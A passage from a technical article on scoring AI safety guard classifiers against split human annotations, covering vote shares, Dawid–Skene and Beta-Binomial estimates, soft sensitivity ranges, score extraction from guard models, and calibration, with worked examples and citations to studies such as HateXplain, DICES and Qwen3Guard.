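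The vote share estimates r directly only if the disagreement is lasting. If there is one true class, the probability that the output is harmful depends on how reliable the annotators are and how common harmful outputs are. If half of all outputs are harmful and each annotator is independently right 80% of the time, two of the three "harmful" votes cancel the two "harmless" votes, and the remaining vote makes "harmful" four times as likely as "harmless". The probability is then 0.8, although the vote share is 0.6. If only one output in ten is harmful, the same vote gives a probability of 0.31.

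Votes are an even poorer guide to responses that are only partly harmful or only partly refuse a request. All five annotators may call a long answer harmful because of one dangerous sentence, which gives r = 1 although nearly all of the text is harmless. An evaluator who wants to know how much of a response is harmful, or how much of a request it refuses, has to ask the annotators directly.

### Best and worst cases need parts

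In the tumour example, the best and worst cases depended on which cells the classifier had picked. An evaluator could treat the sentences of a mixed response as its parts, like those cells. When the partial label comes from a vote share, the natural parts are the raters.

Suppose r = 0.6 again and the guard's score is p = 0.4. The score can be read as a prediction that two of the five raters will object. In the best case, both are among the three who did object, and the overlap is 0.4. In the worst case, they are the two who did not object, and the overlap is 0. If the two are chosen at random, the expected overlap is 0.24. The soft range therefore describes how well the guard predicts *which* raters object.

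Ordinary guards don't predict how individual raters will vote. They give each output a single score that isn't tied to any rater. One of the models that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on HateXplain does have a separate output for each of 106 annotators. But an evaluator who has the individual votes can count that model's matches directly, so the best and worst cases are the same. Best and worst cases are useful for votes only if the model predicts individual raters and the dataset records only vote totals.

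The totals are enough in one situation, when raters differ only in strictness. The people who object to an output are then always the strictest ones. If the prediction is that two of five raters will object and three actually do, the predicted two are the strictest raters, so they must be among the three. The overlap is min(r, p), so the best case is the true value and the worst case is impossible. This no longer holds if different people object to different things.

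### What caused the splits in HateXplain

HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, is a useful test of these readings because its annotators also marked the words that led them to their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training set were contested. In the test set, annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hate speech posts and 35.5% of normal posts.

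Of the 950 contested test posts, 405 (42.6%) were split between hate speech and offensive, with no votes for any other label. The team argues that disagreement is concentrated at this boundary, where annotators agree that something is wrong with a post but must decide how bad it is. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests, because the significance test shows that some categories are contested more often than others but does not test whether 42.6% is more than one would expect.

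For a classifier with only two classes, the amount of disagreement depends on which categories the evaluator merges, even when the votes stay the same. If both hate speech and offensive posts count as harmful, all three annotators agree on those 405 posts, and the contested share of the test set falls from about half to just under 30%. If only hate speech counts, all 405 remain contested.

The marked words help to rule out misreading as the reason annotators disagreed. If some had misread the post, those who chose different labels should often have marked different words. The team measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of words both marked, divided by the number that at least one marked. On the 405 boundary posts, the overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, and more than 0.5 for 58.2%. Many pairs marked exactly the same words. The average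 overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Careless reading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But we can't tell from the overlap whether the annotators had different values or interpreted a vague definition of hate speech differently, because both would lead them to mark the same words. Annotators also notice slurs whichever label they have in mind. The team acknowledges that, with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, any given 2–1 split could still be one person's mistake.

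Muhumuza and colleagues then tested whether training on the disagreement would help. They trained BERT, a language model, in three ways and scored each version against the majority label.

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, contested posts | Average confidence in errors on boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Vote shares | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
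| Each annotator's labels separately | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Neither alternative closed the gap of about 22 points between unanimous and contested posts, and modelling the annotators separately widened it to 28. The team concludes that the problem has to be fixed earlier, in how annotators label the posts. However, accuracy against a majority label is an odd test of a model trained on vote shares, because predicting 0.67 instead of 1 on a 2–1 split cannot raise the score. The lower confidence in the last column suggests that both alternatives learned something about which posts are contested.

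### Is a split vote an error or a finding?

How much annotators disagree also depends on the question they answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a view someone else has written down. To show the difference, they gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators.

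| Question | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. A tweet's vote share therefore depends on the question annotators are asked, and an r of 0.6 in a survey of opinions may be 0 or 1 under a thorough policy. Annotators given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, which is a problem for any dataset whose policy is only a sentence or two.

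One argument for treating a split as an error is that a guard model usually enforces a written policy. If the policy prohibits lock-picking instructions, an annotator who considers them harmless has given the wrong answer, however reasonable that opinion may be. Röttger and colleagues regard disagreement under the prescriptive approach as a reason to act, because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Averaging the votes into r = 0.6 would leave the mistake in the reference labels and penalise a guard that applied the policy correctly. Another advantage of a written policy is that outsiders can read it and object to it.

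Several teams have tied labels more closely to rules. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 proposal for guideline-centred annotation, has annotators record which guidelines they applied to each text, so that others can later trace each label to a rule. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) replaced a single question about anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments with two: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. An earlier pilot with one question reached a kappa of only 0.175, while a 200-comment pilot with two questions reached 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic. Asking two questions also showed that annotators disagreed more about the portrayal than about the subject. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a benchmark in which five language models check each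 query and response against a stated safety rule. Those labels agreed with human annotations 81.6% of the time on average, so stating the rule does not remove all doubt about how to apply it.

If annotators misunderstood the task, Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control. If the policy was vague, they recommend revising it, and if annotators hold different values, they recommend deliberation about whose views should count. No policy covers every case, though, and clearer wording may require a choice between values. The researchers also had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and any two models disagreed on roughly 10–20% of the responses. Vague instructions may explain part of this, because BeaverTails comes without detailed annotation guidelines. A vote share among language models shows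 how much the reference depends on the choice of model, but it does not estimate what any group of people thinks.

Treating a split as a finding makes the most sense when the purpose is to learn what people find harmful. A company may want to know how many of its users would object to a response, and adjudication would discard that information. It could also repeatedly remove the same minority's view. But an evaluator who wants to represent a population has to choose one and recruit enough of its members. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, far more than the usual three to five. It is also difficult to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake without a correct answer to compare with.

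### How the choice of raters changes r

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the DICES dataset for this purpose (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team recruited 123 US raters from different age and ethnic groups, removed 19 for poor work, and kept the other 104 raters' judgements of every conversation.

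Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation with close to a 3–2 vote. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure, so r is 61/104 = 0.59, or 0.64 without the unsure raters. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among the 25 White raters and 70% among the 23 Black raters. If only one of these groups had rated the test set, r and the majority label would depend on which group it was. The overall 0.59 is also not an estimate for the US population, because Aroyo and her co-authors aimed for ethnic groups of equal size.

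Such differences also suggest that raters vary in more than strictness. Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity, gender and age affect ratings in combination, and that the effect of ethnicity depends on how harmful the conversation is. If one group is more sensitive to racial violence and another to medical misinformation, the minimum of r and p is no longer the true overlap.

The rule for combining a rater's answers also affects r. DICES raters answered 16 detailed questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Requiring two would lower the share of "unsafe" votes for the same answers.

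The dataset also has labels from trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for such evaluations. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and on 4% it was the other way round. Neither set of labels is wrong as such, but a guard's sensitivity measured against one is a poor guide to its performance against the other.

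Part of the gap may still come from mistakes. Aroyo and her co-authors say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. Oesterling and colleagues later fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They found that some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even though they were asked to judge the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which looks more like an omission in the policy. A vote share from DICES mixes both kinds of objection with differences in values.

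For a guard that enforces an operator's policy, the evaluator should have experts adjudicate first. They can correct misreadings and clarify the policy, and many contested outputs will then have an r of 0 or 1. If well-informed people still disagree about an output, giving it a partial label is more honest than forcing a decision. For a guard meant to reflect public opinion, the evaluator should keep the votes and spend the money on a larger, better-chosen pool of raters. In both cases, the validation report needs to state which question the raters answered and who they were.

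### From ratings to a value of r

Once the purpose is clear, the evaluator has to turn the ratings into numbers. The next table shows how much the common methods can differ on a single 3–2 vote, and the text below explains the assumptions behind each value.

| Method | r |
|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 |
| Beta-Binomial estimate | 0.57 |
| Dawid–Skene, five equally reliable annotators | 0.80 |
| Dawid–Skene, the three "harmful" voters flag too much | 0.11 |
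| Average on a four-point scale, all five annotators unsure | 0.53 |

#### Vote share

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) calls the vote share a soft majority vote and notes that majority voting assumes equally reliable annotators. The vote share is easy to check and needs no statistical model. It is the natural choice if r is meant to be the share of people who object, though it is noisy when there are few raters.

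*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small safety classifiers for Polish, also called Bielik Guard, that were trained on vote shares. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, with an average of seven to eight ratings per text. The label for each category was the percentage of raters who chose it, so a text with 66% of the votes for hate counts differently from a unanimous one. The researchers regard disagreement as information, and deliberately report no agreement statistics because such statistics assume a single correct label.

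For most of their evaluation, however, they converted both the raters' votes and the classifier's scores into yes-or-no labels. A text belonged to a category if at least 60% of the raters said so, but the classifier flagged it at a score of 0.5. If four of seven raters choose "hate", the vote share is 0.57 and the reference label is "not hate". A classifier that predicts exactly 0.57 flags the text, and this counts as a false positive even though the score matches the vote share. The same happens for every text with a vote share of at least 50% but below 60%. The team also reports a root mean squared error, which compares scores with vote shares without any cut-off. It was 0.122 for the larger model on the main test set.

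For a second test on 3,000 real user prompts, Wróbel and colleagues switched to the prescriptive approach. Two annotators judged each text that any of the compared classifiers had flagged, using that classifier's definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The smaller Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65%. Both approaches are defensible, but the main test measures agreement with a community's opinion, while the second measures agreement with a written taxonomy.

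#### Beta-Binomial estimate

With few votes, a unanimous result is weak evidence of unanimity in the population. The Beta-Binomial estimate allows for this by adding two imaginary votes, one for each side. If k of N annotators say "harmful", then

r = (k + 1) / (N + 2).

A 3–2 vote gives a partial label of 4/7 = 0.57, a 5–0 vote gives 6/7 = 0.86 and a 0–5 vote gives 1/7 = 0.14. The correction shrinks as the number of votes, N, grows, and it treats all annotators alike.

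This estimate can make sensitivity look much too low when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose five annotators voted on each of the 100 outputs in the worked example. The vote shares of groups A to D were 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the estimate changes them to 0.86, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.14. The 60 outputs in group D, which no annotator called harmful, now count as 8.6 harmful outputs. The classifier correctly gives these outputs low scores, so the formula counts most of the 8.6 as missed harm.

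| Sensitivity | Best | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vote shares | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| With Beta-Binomial estimates | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Both rows use the same votes and classifier. Hakimi and colleagues saw a similar drop in real data when they rescored their classifiers on 1,200 comments with three to six annotators each, using hardened predictions and the expected counts from the product formula. Their best classifier's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.77 against majority labels and 0.63 with Beta-Binomial estimates. Both methods ranked classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on GPT-5.2 labels in the same order, so the estimate may still be adequate for ranking. For an absolute sensitivity, an evaluator should at least choose imaginary votes that reflect how rare harm is.

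#### Dawid–Skene estimate

The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 assumes that each output has one true class, and that annotators make different kinds of errors. It estimates both together. The evaluator starts with provisional labels, such as the vote shares, and uses them to calculate how often each annotator says "harmful" for harmful and for harmless outputs. These rates give a new r for each output:

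r = πH / (πH + (1 − π)S).

Here π is the estimated share of harmful outputs, H is the probability of the observed votes if the output is harmful, and S is their probability if it is harmless. H and S are each the product of the individual annotators' rates. The method then re-estimates those rates from the new labels and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the table, π is 0.5. The value of 0.80, calculated earlier, is for five annotators who are each right 80% of the time. The value of 0.11 is for a case where all five recognise 90% of harmful outputs, but the three who voted "harmful" also flag 40% of harmless ones. The two who voted "harmless" flag only 5% of harmless outputs, so their votes outweigh the other three.

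*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when several annotators label the same items and seem to have different systematic biases. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three to seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points without deliberately misleading annotators, and 8.7 to 10.8 when annotators missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. Annotators of harmful content may well have that last bias. But in a simulation, a true label exists by design, and the simulated annotators err independently. If many raters make the same mistake, such as judging the user's message instead of the reply, Dawid–Skene may output the wrong label as the true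 one.

Dawid–Skene is unsuitable when raters have lasting disagreements. If a minority consistently objects to content that the others accept, the method will tend to treat their objections as false alarms and give them less weight. That is correct if the minority misunderstood the policy, but wrong if their view is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. When there are several good annotators, the estimates also tend to be close to 0 or 1, so they preserve little of the original split. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, the best classifier's F1 was 0.77 with both Dawid–Skene and majority labels.

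#### Graded scale

The other methods start from yes-or-no votes, but an evaluator can also ask annotators to rate the degree of harm. After their results on HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues recommend a scale from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement at the boundary. The tumour study offers some indirect support, because it shows that forcing people to choose one class can create disagreement. Its local and reference pathologists often differed more in the single class they assigned a patient than in their written diagnoses.

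A scale also separates cases that a binary vote would count as the same. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had annotators describe the intent behind difficult prompts and rate each prompt as Completely Safe, Uncertain Safe, Uncertain Harmful or Completely Harmful. If we code these ratings as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, three ratings of Uncertain Harmful and two of Uncertain Safe average 0.53, while three of Completely Harmful and two of Completely Safe average 0.60. Both are 3–2 votes in binary terms, but everyone is unsure in the first case, while the second has two firm camps. The averages hardly show this difference, so an evaluator should keep the individual ratings too. Another way to tell the two cases apart would be to let annotators mark every answer they find reasonable.

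The step names describe how certain the annotator is, so a middle value means the annotator is unsure, not that the prompt is moderately harmful. This fits the reading of r as uncertainty. The team set no thresholds for the two uncertain steps, and the coding above assumes that the steps are equally spaced, which may not be true.

Ferrao and colleagues used the scale only during annotation, then merged its steps into safe and harmful. Most of their 1,275 prompts had a single annotator, so for those prompts the graded answer was the only source of a partial label. On prompts with several annotators, disagreements were mostly between neighbouring steps. The team takes this as support for merging, but Uncertain Safe and Uncertain Harmful are also neighbours, and merging turns a disagreement between them into a full contradiction. Cohen's kappa for the merged labels was 0.55, which is unsurprising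 because the prompts were chosen after an ensemble of classifiers had been unsure about them. The new labels contradicted those of the source dataset, WildGuardMix, for 27.5% of the prompts.

A scale of harm must also specify whose reaction it measures. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 annotators to rate AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful others would find it. Annotators consistently gave higher ratings for others, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. They also objected to distorted faces and to images that did not match the prompt, neither of which the categories of harm covered. Dividing a rating by 4 gives a value of r between 0 and 1, but the same image would get a different r from each question.

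## What the classifier's output does to the range

Soft sensitivity depends on both the reference membership r and the classifier's score p, and p affects the soft range as strongly as the labels do.

### The width for a single output

For one output, the overlap can lie anywhere between max(r + p − 1, 0) and min(r, p). If the lower limit is zero, the width of this interval is min(r, p). Otherwise it is min(r, p) − (r + p − 1), which simplifies to 1 − max(r, p), or the smaller of 1 − r and 1 − p. The smaller of the two results is always the right one, so

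width = min(r, 1 − r, p, 1 − p).

The range is widest when r = p = 0.5, where its width is 0.5. Because r and p play the same role in the formula, a confident classifier narrows the range just as much as agreement among annotators does.

To get the range for a whole test set, we add up the widths and divide by Σ r for sensitivity or by Σ (1 − r) for specificity. In the example with 100 outputs, each of the 20 contested outputs has a width of 0.3. These add up to 6, so the range is 6/30 = 0.20 for sensitivity and 6/70 ≈ 0.09 for specificity, as found earlier.

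The labels alone set an upper limit on the range, because no score can make an output's width larger than min(r, 1 − r). In the example, this limit is 8/30 = 0.27 for sensitivity, and a classifier that reproduces every vote share reaches it. The same labels can produce a range of any size from 0 to 0.27, depending on the scores.

Beleites and colleagues write that the gap between best and worst case "largely reflects" the ambiguity of the reference labels. That is a fair description of their tumour classifier, which gave graded probabilities, but it does not hold for classifiers in general. Their sensitivity ranges for normal, low-grade and high-grade tissue were 0.08, 0.25 and 0.12 wide, and the maximum widths possible with those labels were 0.14, 0.36 and 0.18. Each range was therefore between 57% and 69% of its maximum width, and the class with the most ambiguous labels had the widest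 range.

### Yes-or-no flags have no range

Many guard models return only a verdict, so p is 0 or 1 and the range has zero width for every output, however divided the annotators were. A flag amounts to a prediction that all five raters will object, so the predicted objectors must include the three who did.

If the invented classifier flags every output with a score of at least 0.5, groups A and B have p = 1, and groups C and D have p = 0. The overlap is 20 for group A, 6 for group B and 0 for the others, so the best-case, expected and worst-case sensitivities are all 26/30 = 0.867. All three specificities are 66/70 = 0.943. The range is now zero, even though the annotators still disagree about a fifth of the test set.

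A narrow range therefore does not show that the labels were clear. An evaluator who reports one should also report the upper limit set by the labels, which can be calculated without a classifier. The range over possible labels is a different range, found by settling each contested label as harmful or harmless. It does not vanish when the classifier gives plain verdicts.

### Overconfidence raises the expected scores

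These hard flags are the exaggerated scores that, as noted earlier, beat exact reproduction of the vote shares on both expected measures. They do so because expected overlap depends on the product r × p. If two outputs have vote shares of 0.6 and 0.4, moving 0.1 of the classifier's score from the second to the first raises the expected overlap with "harmful" by 0.06 and lowers it by 0.04, a net gain of 0.02. The overlap with "harmless" also gains 0.02, because the second output has the larger share of "harmless" votes. Each further transfer of 0.1 brings the same gain, so the best scores are 1 and 0.

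Beleites and colleagues claim in their conclusions that the soft measures penalise a classifier for overestimating or underestimating how well separated the classes are. The example can test the claim about overestimation, because the hard flags overestimate the separation by treating 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.

| Measure | Vote shares reproduced | Hard flags | Effect of exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
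| Best-case sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.867 | penalised |
| Expected sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.867 | rewarded |
| Worst-case sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.867 | rewarded |
| Expected specificity | 0.931 | 0.943 | rewarded |
| Sens_MAE | 1.00 | 0.867 | penalised |
| Sens_RMSE | 1.00 | 0.769 | penalised |

The claim holds for the weighted error measures, which compare p with r directly, but not for the expected or worst-case values. The best-case value is only a partial safeguard. It drops here because the flags lower group C's scores from 0.4 to 0, but raising group B's from 0.6 to 1 doesn't reduce it. Because softclassval reports the expected value by default, anyone who tunes a guard with it will tend to end up with more extreme scores.

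Sens_MAE protects against exaggeration only if the reference r keeps fractional values. With one yes-or-no label per output, r is 0 or 1, and Sens_MAE equals expected sensitivity. The ordinary Brier score, the unweighted mean of (p − r)² over all outputs, does not have this problem. If each label is a randomly chosen annotator's vote, the p that minimises the average squared error is still the vote share.

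### Getting a score out of a guard model

Most guards built on language models print a verdict but no graded score. Evaluators who need a score usually get it in one of three ways.

The first uses the model's internal probabilities. A guard of the Llama Guard type answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and before choosing a word (strictly, a token) it assigns every candidate a number z, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the logits of the two labels into a probability:

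p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

*TWGuard* (2026) describes a slightly different method, in which p is the probability of the first word if that word is "unsafe", and 1 minus that probability if it is "safe". The two methods give the same p when "safe" and "unsafe" together have all the probability. If "safe" has 0.6, "unsafe" has 0.2 and other words share the remaining 0.2, the first method gives p = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the second gives p = 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. A validation report should state which method the evaluator used, because soft sensitivity depends on the value of p.

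This requires access to the probabilities. According to *CorrectGuard* (2026), standard interfaces to commercial language models generally don't provide them for arbitrary outputs. The evaluator can instead run the guard repeatedly with some randomness and take the share of "unsafe" verdicts as p. The estimate is rough unless the evaluator does many runs. With 20 runs and a true value of 0.5, its standard error is 0.11.

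Repeated runs help little with guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one such guard for text and images, GuardReasoner-VL. After the guard had written its reasoning, 99.8% of the verdict scores were practically 0 or 1. Na also generated the reasoning five times for each case, and two runs gave different verdicts on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. If a guard returns "unsafe" in a fraction p of runs, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never less than min(p, 1 − p). The average width on Na's text cases could therefore be at most 0.025, even if people disagreed about every case.

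The third way is to use a guard with a built-in risk score. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, *FlexGuard*, to give each text a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. A larger language model produced the training scores by following a written rubric with five 20-point severity levels, from benign to extreme. The team then adjusted these scores to agree with the yes-or-no labels in the source datasets, compressing them into 0–40 for safe texts and 40–100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 70 became 28 if the source label was "safe" and 82 if it was "unsafe". The team trained FlexGuard to reproduce the category and the adjusted score, first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Operators choose a threshold to suit their policy, with suggested values of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

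Ding and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that the score agrees with the source labels and tracks severity. On 1,000 texts, the rank correlation between the larger model's scores and human severity ratings was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. A FlexGuard score of 60 does not mean that 60% of annotators would object, or that the text has a 60% chance of being harmful. Dividing the score by 100 gives a suitable p only if r is also a degree of harm, such as an average rating on a graded scale.

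The team's test set, FlexBench, has human severity ratings for 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, so the same texts can be scored under all three policies. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each policy. FlexGuard's fell from 84.0 to 78.3. Part of such a drop occurs because F1 falls when unsafe items become rarer, and half of the prompts count as unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 under both policies would go from an F1 of 83 to 71. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two guards, and FlexGuard's F1 clearly fell less on prompts.

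### Rescaling changes the sensitivity but not the ranking

Scores from these methods are on different scales, and soft sensitivity depends on the scale. The most common way to adjust the scale is temperature scaling, which divides the logit of each score by a constant T, the temperature. This raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/T. For example, a score of 0.9 has odds of 9. Setting T = 2 lowers the odds to 3 and the score to 0.75, while T = 0.5 raises the odds to 81 and the score to 0.99.

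Temperature scaling never changes the order of the outputs, and scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5. Any measure based only on ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one), stays the same. So do the flags at a threshold of 0.5. The soft measures for the 100 outputs change a great deal:

| Temperature | Scores of groups A, B, C, D | Worst-case sensitivity | Expected sensitivity | Best-case sensitivity | Expected specificity |
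|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 1 (original) | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.99, 0.84, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| close to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The classifier separates harmful outputs from harmless ones equally well in all four rows. But an evaluator who took the rows for four competing products might conclude that the last was much better than the others and had the clearest test set. Soft sensitivities can be meaningfully compared between classifiers only after their scores are put on a common scale. The obvious choice is a calibrated scale, where a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the output is harmful.

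### How well calibrated guard models are

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are harmful, so that about 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 are harmful. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a bin has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, its gap is 15 percentage points.

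Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). On one prompt benchmark they examined closely, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90–100%. With scores that extreme, the width for an output is at most 0.1, even if the annotators split evenly. WildGuard classified prompts containing jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%.

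*Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 newer and older guards and finds a similar mismatch. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was best at ranking, with an average area under the precision–recall curve of 94.1 out of 100, but its calibration error was 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard, the model introduced in the paper, ranked slightly less well, at 92.7, and had the lowest calibration error, 8.8%. Qwen3Guard's calibration error varied from 3.2% on one set of responses to 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Some of that 26.9% probably reflects a policy difference rather than overconfidence, because the researchers ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode and the benchmark's policy is permissive.

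Calibration can be easy to improve. Na also built a guard that gives a score directly, without written reasoning, and a single temperature lowered its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. But an improvement on one kind of input may not carry over to another. The models in *CorrectGuard* estimate the chance that a guard's verdict is correct. On datasets unlike their training data, they still ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones, but even the best model's estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard decides a case only if its confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on development data. Without special calibration training, the guard decided far fewer cases when the type of input changed, so the threshold no longer worked as intended. Evaluators should therefore check calibration on the kind of traffic the guard will handle, using outputs that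 were not used to fit the temperature.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

These studies compare scores with yes-or-no labels. If r is a vote share, a guard can pass such a test and still be far too confident about contested outputs.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with a small artificial dataset of three clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first class. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels therefore treated that class as always right there, and chose T = 0.62, which made the scores more extreme. The calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the error against labels drawn from the annotators' votes rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

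The 100-output example is an extreme case because the classifier's scores are on the correct side of 0.5 for every majority label, so lowering the temperature always improves the fit to those labels. The best fit is a temperature of zero, which turns the scores into the hard flags in the last row of the table above. Calibrating the classifier on majority labels would therefore give a good calibration result, but it would also raise expected sensitivity to 0.867 and eliminate the soft range.

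The remedy is to fit the temperature to the vote shares. In the example, this gives T ≈ 0.57 and scores of 0.98, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.02 for the four groups. The contested scores are still too extreme, because the original scores are too close to 0.5 on the 80 clear outputs and slightly too far from it on the 20 contested ones, and no single temperature can correct both. A more flexible adjustment could correct both by treating parts of the scale differently.

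An evaluator does not need every annotator's vote for this. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as the full distribution of votes. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is linear in the label, so over many items the random votes average out to the vote shares. A majority label can't replace the random vote, because on a 3–2 split it always takes the side with three votes. Using the full distribution, their best method reduced calibration error by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The experiments used photographs, pairs of sentences and skin images, and the disagreement in the skin images was simulated. The reasoning should apply equally to votes on harm, but the improvement may be larger or smaller.

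Good calibration to vote shares also tends to widen the soft range. The closer p is to r, the closer the width is to its upper limit of min(r, 1 − r). A guard that correctly expresses doubt about contested outputs will therefore look less certain in a soft evaluation than one that is confidently wrong about how people would vote. Sens_RMSE and the Brier score do not have this drawback and are better suited to checking whether the guard's scores resemble the votes.

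### Guards with a middle category

Some guards express doubt through a third category instead of a score. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which its policy defines as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is judging it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how the developers built this category. They had few examples that people had labelled controversial, so they split their training data into halves and trained two models on the first half, one strict and one loose, by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the second half, and texts on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, and afterwards used a larger model to clean up the labels. (The team writes that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but also that the strict model had the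 extra safe examples, so one of these statements is presumably a slip.)

The category therefore marks texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe in the training data. Two models disagreed about these texts, but human annotators might not. An evaluator with individual votes could check by comparing the vote shares of the three categories.

The evaluator must also give "controversial" a numerical value. Suppose a guard of this type labels group A unsafe, groups B and C controversial and group D safe:

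| Value of "controversial" | Worst-case sensitivity | Expected sensitivity | Best-case sensitivity | Expected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counts as unsafe) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0 (counts as safe) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A value of 0 or 1 produces no range, while 0.5 produces the widest range the labels allow. The 0.5 is a convention, and the training procedure does not make it a probability. For a guard that will either block or allow each text, the first and last rows are more useful because they describe settings an operator can choose.

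Nvidia's AegisGuard offered the same choice earlier. *AEGIS* (2024) introduced it as part of a family of safety models trained on a new dataset, in which annotators could label a text "Needs Caution". *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) explains that the Defensive version learned to treat this label as unsafe and the Permissive version as safe. These are two separately trained models, whereas Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes are two readings of the same output. The next table compares F1 scores on prompts. The Qwen3Guard results are for the 8-billion-parameter model and come from the Qwen3Guard report, and the AegisGuard results come from Choi and colleagues.

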